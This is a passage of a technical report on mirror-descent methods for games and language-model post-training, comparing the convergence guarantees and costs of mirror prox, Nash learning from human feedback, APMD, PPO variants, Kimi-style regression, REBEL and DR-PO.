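η⟨g(w_t), u − w_t⟩ ≤ D(u‖z_t) − D(u‖z_{t+1}) + η⟨g(w_t) − g(z_t), z_{t+1} − w_t⟩ − D(z_{t+1}‖w_t) − D(w_t‖z_t).

If the payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and η ≤ 1, the gains change by no more than the strategies do. By Pinsker's inequality, D is at least half the squared distance. The last three terms therefore add up to at most zero. Summing over rounds leaves only the distance term, so the duality gap of the average w_t is at most 2 ln A/(ηT) when both players have A actions. In matching pennies with η = 1, this bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after 139 rounds, or 278 evaluations of the gains. With the ordinary bound, the same guarantee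 takes about 55,000 rounds.

Optimistic multiplicative weights replaces g(z_t) in the provisional step with the gains from the previous provisional point, so it needs only one new evaluation of g per round. It also reaches a rate of 1/T, but the upper limit on η is somewhat smaller.

These methods can also make the last iterate converge. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies with η = 0.5, a mirror-prox round multiplies the distance to equilibrium by 0.90, while an ordinary update multiplies it by 1.12. In *Last-Iterate Convergence*, Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved that the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights converges if the equilibrium is unique, but they gave no rate. Cai and colleagues later showed that convergence can be arbitrarily slow even with two actions per player, so any rate has to depend on the particular game.

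### Two results for preference games from 2025

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*, applied mirror prox to the regularised preference game. Both steps of their algorithm include the penalty for diverging from the reference policy. In this report's notation, η can be as large as 2 however small β is, so each iteration can shrink the bound by a factor of 1+2β. For β ≤ ½, the divergence of the regularised equilibrium from the last policy after K iterations is at most (1+2β)^(−K)/(2β).

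The table compares three methods for β = 0.01 and a target divergence of 0.01, ignoring constants. One evaluation means computing every response's win rate against a policy, which takes many individual comparisons.

| Method | Divergence after N evaluations | Evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | 1/(β²N) | 1,000,000 |
| Magnetic mirror descent | (1+β²)^(−N)/β | 92,000 |
| Nash mirror prox | (1+2β)^(−N/2)/β | 930 |

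The advantage is smaller in the original game without the penalty. The method then needs about 1/ε iterations, up to logarithmic factors, with β chosen to suit ε. For 1,000 responses and a shortfall of 0.01, the theorem requires about 95,000 evaluations, more than the 34,500 for plain self-play. For a shortfall of 0.001, it requires 1.2 million, compared with 3.5 million for self-play. However, the method's guarantee applies to its last policy, while the guarantee for self-play applies to the average policy.

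A neural network can only approximate each step. For β = 0.01 and an error of 0.01 in the regularised game, the theorem for inexact steps requires log-probabilities accurate to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for every response, up to a common constant. The practical version uses ordinary gradient steps instead of aiming for this accuracy, with penalties that pull the policy towards the reference and towards a slowly moving average of past parameters.

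In synthetic games, this version was no better than the strongest alternative after 500 steps but outperformed all of them from about 1,000 steps onward. Tiapkin and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B, using another Gemma-2B model to judge preferences. In comparisons scored by this judge rather than by people, their model's responses beat those of Nash-MD 64% of the time and those of the same method without the moving-average penalty 54% of the time.

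The reference penalty also shifts the equilibrium. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, removed the penalty and used optimistic multiplicative weights. They proved that, after an initial phase, the last iterate converges geometrically to an equilibrium of the original game, provided some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. Their result does not require the equilibrium to be unique, as earlier work did.

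The assumption is strong because it implies that every response, even a nonsensical one, wins exactly half of its comparisons against the equilibrium policy. With two responses, the assumption holds only if people are indifferent between them.

The rate also depends on p_min, the smallest probability in the equilibrium that the method approaches. The exponent in the geometric rate is proportional to p_min³, and the bound on the initial phase contains a factor of 1/p_min⁶. With 1,000 responses, p_min is at most 0.001, so that factor is at least 10¹⁸. Earlier bounds were exponential in 1/p_min. Chen and colleagues believe their bounds are still loose.

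In Chen and colleagues' tests on games with ten actions, their method's duality gap fell geometrically in every game, while the regularised methods levelled off at an error set by β. Their method also did best with neural-network policies in games with 100 actions. They generated most of these games so that a suitable equilibrium existed, and lacked the computing resources to test the method on a language model.

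## Language-model post-training: mirror descent with a moving reference policy

Post-training adapts a language model after its initial training on text. Many post-training runs use a fixed reward, such as 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one, unlike a preference game, where the gain of a response depends on the opponent's policy. With a fixed reward, the task is a one-step decision problem. A prompt x is drawn from a fixed distribution, the model writes a complete response y, and the reward r(x,y) depends only on x and y. The policy π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes the whole response y given x, and J(π) is the policy's expected reward.

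Training starts from a base model π_base that already answers some prompts well. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, ask which algorithms make good use of this start. They measure the quality of the base model by its response coverage,

C_base = E_x[1/π_base(Y*_x|x)],

where Y*_x is the set of responses with the highest reward for prompt x. The fraction 1/π_base(Y*_x|x) is the average number of responses one must sample before an optimal one appears. If the model solves every prompt one time in a thousand, C_base = 1,000.

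The simplest way to use this coverage is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. All N responses are suboptimal with probability at most C_base/N. Huang and colleagues look for training algorithms with a comparable guarantee. They call an algorithm coverage-preserving if the number of samples and gradient steps it needs to reach an error of ε is at most polynomial in C_base, 1/ε and the complexity of the policy class.

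### Exact mirror descent from a base model

With a fixed reward, multiplicative weights adds the same gains in every round. After t exact updates from π_0 = π_base, the policy is

π_t(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) exp(tηr(x,y)).

To bound its error, we fix a prompt x. Let r* be the highest reward for x, J_x(π) the expected reward of π on x, p_t the probability that π_t writes an optimal response, and Z_t the average of exp(ηr) under π_t. The update multiplies the probability of every optimal response by exp(ηr*)/Z_t, so

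ln(p_{t+1}/p_t) = ηr* − ln Z_t.

Averaging ln(π_{t+1}/π_t) = ηr − ln Z_t over the responses of π_{t+1} gives

KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) = ηJ_x(π_{t+1}) − ln Z_t.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes Z_t:

η(r* − J_x(π_{t+1})) = ln(p_{t+1}/p_t) − KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) ≤ ln(p_{t+1}/p_t).

When we sum over t updates, the intermediate probabilities cancel and leave at most ln(1/p_0). The expected reward never falls, so the latest gap is no larger than the average gap, which is at most ln(1/p_0)/(ηt). Averaging over prompts and using the concavity of the logarithm gives

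J* − J(π_t) ≤ ln C_base/(ηt).

This bound falls as 1/t because the reward does not change. The inequality above evaluates each updated policy with the same reward that produced the update, so the step term of the experts bound disappears and η need not shrink as the number of updates grows.

Starting from the base model also reduces the distance term. For responses of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the numerator is ln A ≈ 11,500 with a uniform start, but only ln C_base ≈ 6.9 with a base model for which C_base = 1,000.

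A few very hard prompts can make C_base large. If the model solves 99% of prompts half the time and the rest one time in a million, C_base is about 10,000 and its logarithm is 9.2. The average of ln(1/p_0), which the proof bounds by ln C_base, is 0.82. Neither bound is finite if the base model has zero probability of giving an optimal response to some prompt. For such cases, Huang and colleagues extend their main result to comparator policies that need not be optimal.

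The 1/t bound can be very loose. With rewards of 0 and 1, C_base = 1,000 on every prompt and η = 1, it guarantees an error of 0.01 after 691 updates, while the exact policy reaches that error after 12. As in the earlier analysis of natural policy gradient, the true error decays geometrically at a rate set by the gap between the best and second-best rewards. The bound is tighter when that gap is small.

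### One large step or many small ones

The exact policy depends on η and t only through their product. One update with η = 691 therefore gives the same policy as 691 updates with η = 1. That single large update maximises

J(π) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_base),

which is the usual objective of post-training with a KL penalty to the base model. If a learner could solve every problem exactly, there would be no reason to take small steps.

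A language model has to approach each solution by gradient ascent on its parameters, and Huang and colleagues show that solving the single large problem this way can be exponentially harder than solving the sequence of small ones. Their example uses REINFORCE, a 1992 method that follows the gradient of the expected reward and is the basis of PPO. The example has one prompt and a softmax policy. Each response has its own parameter, or logit, and the gradients are exact, so neither shared parameters nor sampling noise can cause the difficulty.

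For a target error ε ≤ 1/64, there are ⌈1/ε⌉ + 2 responses. The first has reward 1 and starting probability 1/6, and the second has reward 1 − 3ε and starting probability 1/3. The others have reward 0 and split the remaining probability of 1/2 equally. C_base is 6, so best-of-N sampling finds the optimal response within a few attempts.

REINFORCE changes the logit of response i in proportion to π(i)(r(i) − J(π)). With ε = 0.01, the expected reward at the start is 0.49. The gradient is 0.085 for the best response and 0.16 for the second-best, because the second-best response is twice as likely and has almost the same reward. For each of the hundred worthless responses, it is −0.0025. The policy therefore makes the worthless responses less likely mainly by raising the logit of the second-best response, which also takes probability from the best one. A multiplicative update would raise the two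 logits by η and 0.97η, so the best response would become more likely relative to the second-best from the first step.

Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. During the collapse, the expected reward rises at every step, while the expected number of samples needed to find the best response grows from 6 to e^{1/(4√ε)}, up to a constant. Recovery is very slow because the gradient for the best response has that response's probability as a factor, and the probability is now very small.

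A KL penalty to the base model does not prevent the collapse. An error of ε is possible only if the penalty is weak, with η at least ln 4/(3ε), which is about 46 when ε = 0.01. The penalty raises the effective reward of a response that has become rare, but REINFORCE multiplies this increase by the response's tiny probability. The table gives proved lower bounds on the number of steps before REINFORCE reaches an error of ε and stays there, for a learning rate of 0.2.

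| Target error ε | With a KL penalty of any strength | Without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 680 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.0001 | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 10²⁷⁰ |

The exponential growth matters only at high accuracy, because a policy stuck on the second-best response is just 3ε below the best reward. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that REINFORCE reaches any desired accuracy with complexity polynomial in C_base and 1/ε, but it does not show a large loss of reward.

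The loss is larger in a less extreme example. Huang and colleagues used 102 responses. The first had a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/16, the second had a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 1/3, and the rest had a reward of 0. REINFORCE with a penalty for diverging from the base model (η ≈ 23.6) went through a long plateau and took 7,364 exact gradient steps to reach an expected reward of 0.99.

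### Resetting the reference policy

Their remedy is approximate policy mirror descent, or APMD. In each outer iteration t, APMD makes the latest policy π_t the reference for the KL penalty. The exact solution of the new problem is the mirror-descent target

π*_t(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) exp(ηr(x,y)).

An inner loop of gradient steps then trains π_{t+1} to approximate this target. A small η keeps the target close to the reference, so the inner problem is easy. Moving the reference lets the improvements accumulate, as they do in exact mirror descent. A strong penalty for diverging from a fixed base model would make the problem equally easy but stop the policy from improving much.

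The main theorem states how accurate the inner loops must be. If

KL(π_{t+1}‖π*_t) ≤ 1/(64 C_base T² ln(eT))

in every one of T outer iterations, then the error of the last policy is at most ln(2C_base)/(ηT), almost the same as for exact updates. Coverage survives too. With probability at least 1 − 1/(2√(ln(eT))) over prompts, every policy in the run produces optimal responses at least half as often as the base model did.

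For C_base = 1,000, η = 1 and a target error of 0.01, the theorem requires 761 outer iterations and a KL error of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹² in each. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences in probability between the policy and its target therefore sum to less than 3 × 10⁻⁶. The coverage guarantee then applies to at least 82% of prompts.

The proof shows why the tolerance is so small. An exact update never lowers the probability p_t of an optimal response. An approximate one with KL error k_t on a given prompt satisfies

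√p_{t+1} ≥ √p_t − √k_t.

To preserve most of √p_0 over T updates, each √k_t has to be of order √p_0/T, so k_t has to be of order p_0/T². Averaging over prompts replaces p_0 with 1/C_base. Before substituting the tolerance, the full bound on the final error is

E[ln(1/p_0)]/(ηT) + (1/η) Σ_t k_t + (2√e/η) √(C_base Σ_t k_t/(t+1)),

where k_t is now the average KL error over prompts. The first term is the error of exact mirror descent. The second is the reward that inexact updates can lose directly, and the third accounts for lost coverage. The third term dominates the other error term when the KL errors are small, because it depends on their square root. With adversarial gains, the tolerance for inexact KL steps can be exponentially small in T. The fixed reward makes it polynomial.

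In the example with 102 responses, Huang and colleagues ran APMD with η ≈ 0.78, also with exact gradients. With 100 gradient steps between resets, it reached a reward of 0.99 after 2,911 steps, in its thirtieth outer iteration. Exact mirror descent with the same η needs 30 updates, so each inner loop had almost solved its problem. With 10 steps between resets, APMD reached the same reward in 520 gradient steps, the fewest among the five inner-loop lengths they tried. Solving each inner problem accurately is sufficient for the guarantee, but it wasn't the fastest choice in this example.

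As in MDPO, a single step between resets would be too few, because the KL penalty would then have no effect.

### PPO with and without clipping

The theorem reduces the analysis of an algorithm to its inner loop. Huang and colleagues first apply it to PPO-NoClip, a simplified PPO with reference resets. In each outer iteration, PPO-NoClip draws N prompts and one response to each from π_t. It then takes K gradient steps on

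E_{π_t}[(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) × (r(x,y) − (1/η) ln(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)))].

The first ratio is an importance weight, which corrects for sampling the responses from π_t rather than the policy being trained. The expression equals the expected reward minus the KL penalty to π_t. GRPO, a widely used variant of PPO, compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt, whereas the simplified algorithm uses the rewards directly.

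The end-to-end guarantee assumes softmax-linear policies (the log-linear policies above) with parameters θ and a fixed vector φ(x,y) of d features for each prompt and complete response. It also assumes that the reward is linear in the same features, r = θ*·φ. The exact target then has parameters θ_t + ηθ*, so the policy class always contains it. These assumptions model a network with frozen internal features and a trainable final layer.

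The objective is not concave even with these policies, but Huang and colleagues prove a local form of concavity. It weakens as the ratio of the target's probabilities to the current policy's grows. Let B be the largest length of φ times the length of θ*. With η = 1/B, the probability ratio stays below e⁴ ≈ 55 and the importance weights stay below e⁸ ≈ 3,000 throughout the inner loop. Neither limit depends on ε or C_base, and this is enough for polynomial bounds.

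The total cost follows from three quantities. The number of outer iterations is of order B/ε, up to logarithms. The KL tolerance is of order ε²/(B²C_base), and an inner loop needs a number of steps inversely proportional to it. Multiplying gives

C_base B³/ε³ gradient steps,

and about d times as many sampled responses. For C_base = 1,000, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is a billion gradient steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

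In the coverage-collapse example, the order is 1/ε³, while the lower bound for REINFORCE is exponential in 1/√ε. At ε = 0.0001, the polynomial is at least 10¹², which is larger than the proved minimum of 6 × 10¹⁰ steps for REINFORCE with a penalty. At ε = 0.00005, the proved minimum for REINFORCE is larger.

PPO-Lite adds PPO's clipping to the same scheme, limiting the importance weights to the interval from e^{−2ηR} to e^{2ηR}, where R is the largest absolute reward. This is the narrowest interval guaranteed to leave the exact target unclipped. With η = 1/R, it runs from 0.14 to 7.4. PPO's usual interval, 0.8 to 1.2, would match an η of roughly 0.1/R. Huang and colleagues suggest tuning η and the interval together, with tighter clipping when the KL penalty is stronger.

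Clipping limits how much a few responses with very large weights can distort the estimated objective. PPO-Lite therefore needs at most on the order of C_base R³ ln|Π|/ε³ samples for any finite policy class Π that contains the targets, however large the importance weights become during training. This guarantee assumes that an inner optimiser solves the clipped problem almost exactly. There is no general bound on the number of gradient steps the optimiser needs, because the clipped objective is not differentiable everywhere. For softmax-linear policies, the KL penalty alone limits the weights, so clipping does not improve the guarantee.

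This analysis uses clipping in addition to the KL penalty, and it is not known whether clipping alone can preserve coverage. The reference also has a separate role from the importance weights, because a version that draws fresh responses at every step needs no weights, but its proof still depends on a strong penalty for moving away from the latest reference.

### Fitting log-probability ratios to rewards

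A second family of methods turns the mirror-descent step into a regression. Taking logarithms of the target gives

(1/η) ln(π*_t(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) = r(x,y) − b*_t(x), with b*_t(x) = (1/η) ln E_{π_t}[exp(ηr(x,y))].

The right-hand side is the reward minus a normalising constant that is the same for every response to a prompt. An algorithm can therefore sample responses from π_t and train the new policy to minimise the squared difference between the two sides. It needs no importance weights or separate KL penalty, because the log-ratio already keeps the new policy close to π_t. The constant is hard to compute because it involves an average over all possible responses.

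The company Moonshot used this approach in 2025 to train its models Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2. For K2, it replaced the constant with the mean reward of the sampled responses. The K1.5 report describes both this method and a sampled estimate of the constant. The mean approximates the constant well when η is small. If 10% of responses have reward 1 and the rest 0, the mean is 0.1, while the constant is 0.16 at η = 1 and 0.88 at η = 20.

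Huang and colleagues show that the Kimi loss with the mean reward equals the squared error in the log-ratios, centred for each prompt, plus

(1/η²) E_x[KL(π_t‖π)²].

The extra term pulls the policy towards π_t, so even an exact minimiser differs from the mirror-descent target. Setting η to order √ε controls this bias but requires more outer iterations. In return, the regression is convex for softmax-linear policies.

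REBEL, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes two responses to the same prompt and fits the difference of their log-ratios to the difference of their rewards, so the constant cancels. The original analysis assumes that the distribution supplying the responses has good coverage. Huang and colleagues draw both responses from π_t and prove that repeated resets preserve the coverage of the base model.

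The table shows how the guaranteed cost scales with ε when C_base and B are fixed, ignoring logarithms. All rows except PPO-Lite's assume softmax-linear policies.

| Method | Treatment of the normalising constant | Gradient steps | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-NoClip | not needed | 1/ε³ | 1/ε³ |
| PPO-Lite | not needed | no general bound | 1/ε³ |
| Kimi-style, mean reward | replaced by the mean reward | 1/ε^{3.5} | 1/ε^{3.5} |
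| Kimi-style, sampled constant | estimated from about 1/ε responses per prompt | 1/ε³ | 1/ε⁴ |
| REBEL with both responses from π_t | cancels between the two responses | 1/ε³ | 1/ε³ |

REBEL's sample bound depends only logarithmically on the number of features, whereas the bounds for PPO-NoClip and the mean-reward version of Kimi grow linearly with that number.

Online versions of DPO, a popular method for learning from preferences, sample from the latest policy π_t without resetting the reference, so π_base stays in the log-ratio. Huang and colleagues warn that such methods are prone to coverage collapse. For softmax-linear policies with observed rewards and a fresh batch at every step, the gradient of the squared loss is proportional to that of penalised REINFORCE, so the two methods make identical updates when their learning rates are matched.

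### What the mean reward does to the update

In February 2026, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, worked out which policy minimises the Kimi loss with the mean reward. It is the exact solution of a different mirror-descent step, which maximises

E_π[r] − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t) − (ηλ/2) χ²(π‖π_t).

The last penalty, χ²(π‖π_t), is the average under π_t of (π(y|x)/π_t(y|x) − 1)², so it grows quickly when π makes a response many times more likely than π_t does. The number λ makes the new probabilities sum to one. When rewards are 0 or 1, the current accuracy is p and η is large, the weight on χ² is about p(1−p)/2. As η grows further, the weight on χ² stays near this value, while the weight on the KL penalty goes to zero.

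The effect is strongest when the model is usually wrong. With η = 20, one exact mirror-descent step raises accuracy on a prompt from either 10% or 1% to almost 100%. With the mean reward, the same step raises accuracy from 10% to 90%, but from 1% to only 38%.

This caution helps when the learner has few samples. Suppose the model solves a prompt 1% of the time and the algorithm draws 16 responses. For each response, it estimates the constant or the mean from the other 15. With probability 0.86, none of these 15 is correct, and both estimates are zero. If one is correct, the target log-probability of a wrong response falls by 17.3 with the sampled constant but by 1.3 with the sampled mean, so the first target is much more sensitive to one lucky response. According to Xu and colleagues' analysis, the sampled constant becomes reliable only when the number of responses exceeds about 1/p, where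 p is the success rate, or 100 in this example. Beyond that point, its faster exact update becomes an advantage.

They trained two models on about 17,000 mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. In each round, the algorithm drew 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and then took 16 gradient steps, each on a different part of the batch. The scores are average accuracies, in per cent, on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, with 32 attempts per problem.

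| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GSPO, a more stable variant of GRPO | 13.8 | 44.0 |
| Policy gradient with a fresh batch for every step | 18.5 | |
| Kimi-style, mean reward | 17.6 to 19.6 | 42.6 to 44.0 |

The ranges cover three values of η for the smaller model and two for the larger one. The smaller model scored 19.6 with both the largest and the smallest η, and 17.6 with the middle value, so differences of one or two points may be noise. On this evidence, the mean-reward method clearly beat GRPO but only matched GSPO on the larger model.

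On the smaller model, it also roughly matched the policy gradient with fresh batches while processing tokens 4.5 times as fast, because generating responses in large batches is more efficient. The version with a sampled constant was unstable and could collapse even with a much smaller η, as the analysis of small samples predicts.

### An earlier multi-step guarantee

The one-step model treats a response as a single action. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) instead treats each partial response as a state and each addition to it as an action, so the analysis needs Q-values. The reward function is learned from human comparisons of pairs of responses.

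The "reset" in this algorithm, DR-PO, means that the learner picks a random partial response from a dataset and continues from there, instead of always starting from a prompt. This is easy with a language model, which can continue any text, and it exposes the learner to states that a good policy would visit. The reference for the KL penalty stays fixed at π_SFT, the model that earlier supervised training produced and that also generated the data.

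The analysed version fits a Q-function to the rewards of the sampled continuations and then takes a natural-policy-gradient step in every state, with an added penalty of weight λ for divergence from π_SFT. If responses have H steps and a total reward of at most r_max, the gap to a comparator policy is at most the sum of

- an error in the learned reward, which falls like 1/√M with M human comparisons;
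- an error in the Q-functions, which falls like 1/√N with N sampled continuations per update;
- an optimisation error of 2H^{3/2} r_max ln C/√T; and
- a bias of λH ln C from the fixed reference.

C is the largest ratio of the comparator's state-action probabilities to those of π_SFT. The last two terms depend on the logarithm of the starting model's coverage, as in the one-step bound. The rate in T is slower because the estimated Q-values change between updates, so the proof uses the general regret argument. With H = 53, r_max = 1 and C = 1,000, bringing the optimisation error below 0.033 takes about 26 billion updates. In the one-step problem with a fixed reward, C_base = 1,000 and η = 1, exact mirror descent needs about 210 updates.

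The first error also contains coverage factors, one of which measures how far a policy can move from the data within the limit set by the KL penalty. This factor grows as T increases or λ falls, because a policy that moves further from the data can exploit more of the learned reward's mistakes. More optimisation can therefore weaken the guarantee unless more human comparisons are collected.

Chang and colleagues' experiments used a PPO-style update instead of the natural-gradient step in the theorem. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with human-written ones. DR-PO's win rate was 70%, PPO's 62% and DPO's 53%, averaged over three seeds. In a separate test with one seed, the win rate was 61% when every response started from the prompt and 69% when every response started from a partial summary. Mixtures of the two had win rates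 in between. These results support the choice of starting states but provide little evidence about the 1/√T bound.

### Step sizes and inner loops in real training runs

Several well-known training recipes move the reference. Huang and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL, which reset it periodically, and the two Kimi models, which use the latest policy as the reference in every iteration. ProRL reports that the KL penalty for moving away from a fixed reference can come to dominate the loss and slow the updates, and it resets the reference to counteract this. Other successful recipes, such as DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, use no KL penalty and rely on clipping. These recipes show that resets are compatible with good results, but not that they are necessary.

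Even the recipes with resets fall far short of the theorems' conditions. Huang and colleagues note that inner loops commonly take one to four gradient steps, while their guarantee needs enough steps to solve each inner problem almost exactly. Xu and colleagues' run for the smaller model had 495 resets, 7,920 gradient steps and about 4 million responses. By comparison, the bound for the Kimi-style method with the mean reward is of order 6 × 10¹⁰ gradient steps for C_base = 1,000, B = 1 and ε = 0.01.

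The step sizes also differ. The proofs for PPO-NoClip and the Kimi-style methods use η of at most about 1/B, so one update changes the policy only moderately. Xu and colleagues used η between 10 and 200 with rewards of −1 and 1. At η = 200, an exact update would multiply the odds of a correct response against a wrong one by e⁴⁰⁰. The real updates were far smaller, because using the mean reward keeps the target closer to the current policy and training takes only 16 gradient steps towards that target.

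Nobody has yet shown that the coverage collapse described by the theorem limits large models. Huang and colleagues did not train a language model. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the method closest to REINFORCE, policy gradient with fresh batches, came within about a point of the best score. That score is an average accuracy, so it does not measure whether correct answers to the hardest problems became rarer during training, as they would under coverage collapse. A direct test would be to estimate the probability of a correct answer on each prompt at several points in a run, and to compare runs with fixed and moving references.

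Moving the reference also removes a protection against errors in a learned reward. Developers commonly keep the policy close to the initial model because a learned reward is reliable only for responses like those in its training data. Under exact mirror descent with resets, the policy tends towards the responses with the highest modelled reward, however far they lie from that data, so the guarantee applies only to the reward model's score. Checking answers automatically avoids much of this problem. In its earlier DeepSeekMath recipe for learned rewards, DeepSeek reset the reference when it retrained the reward model.
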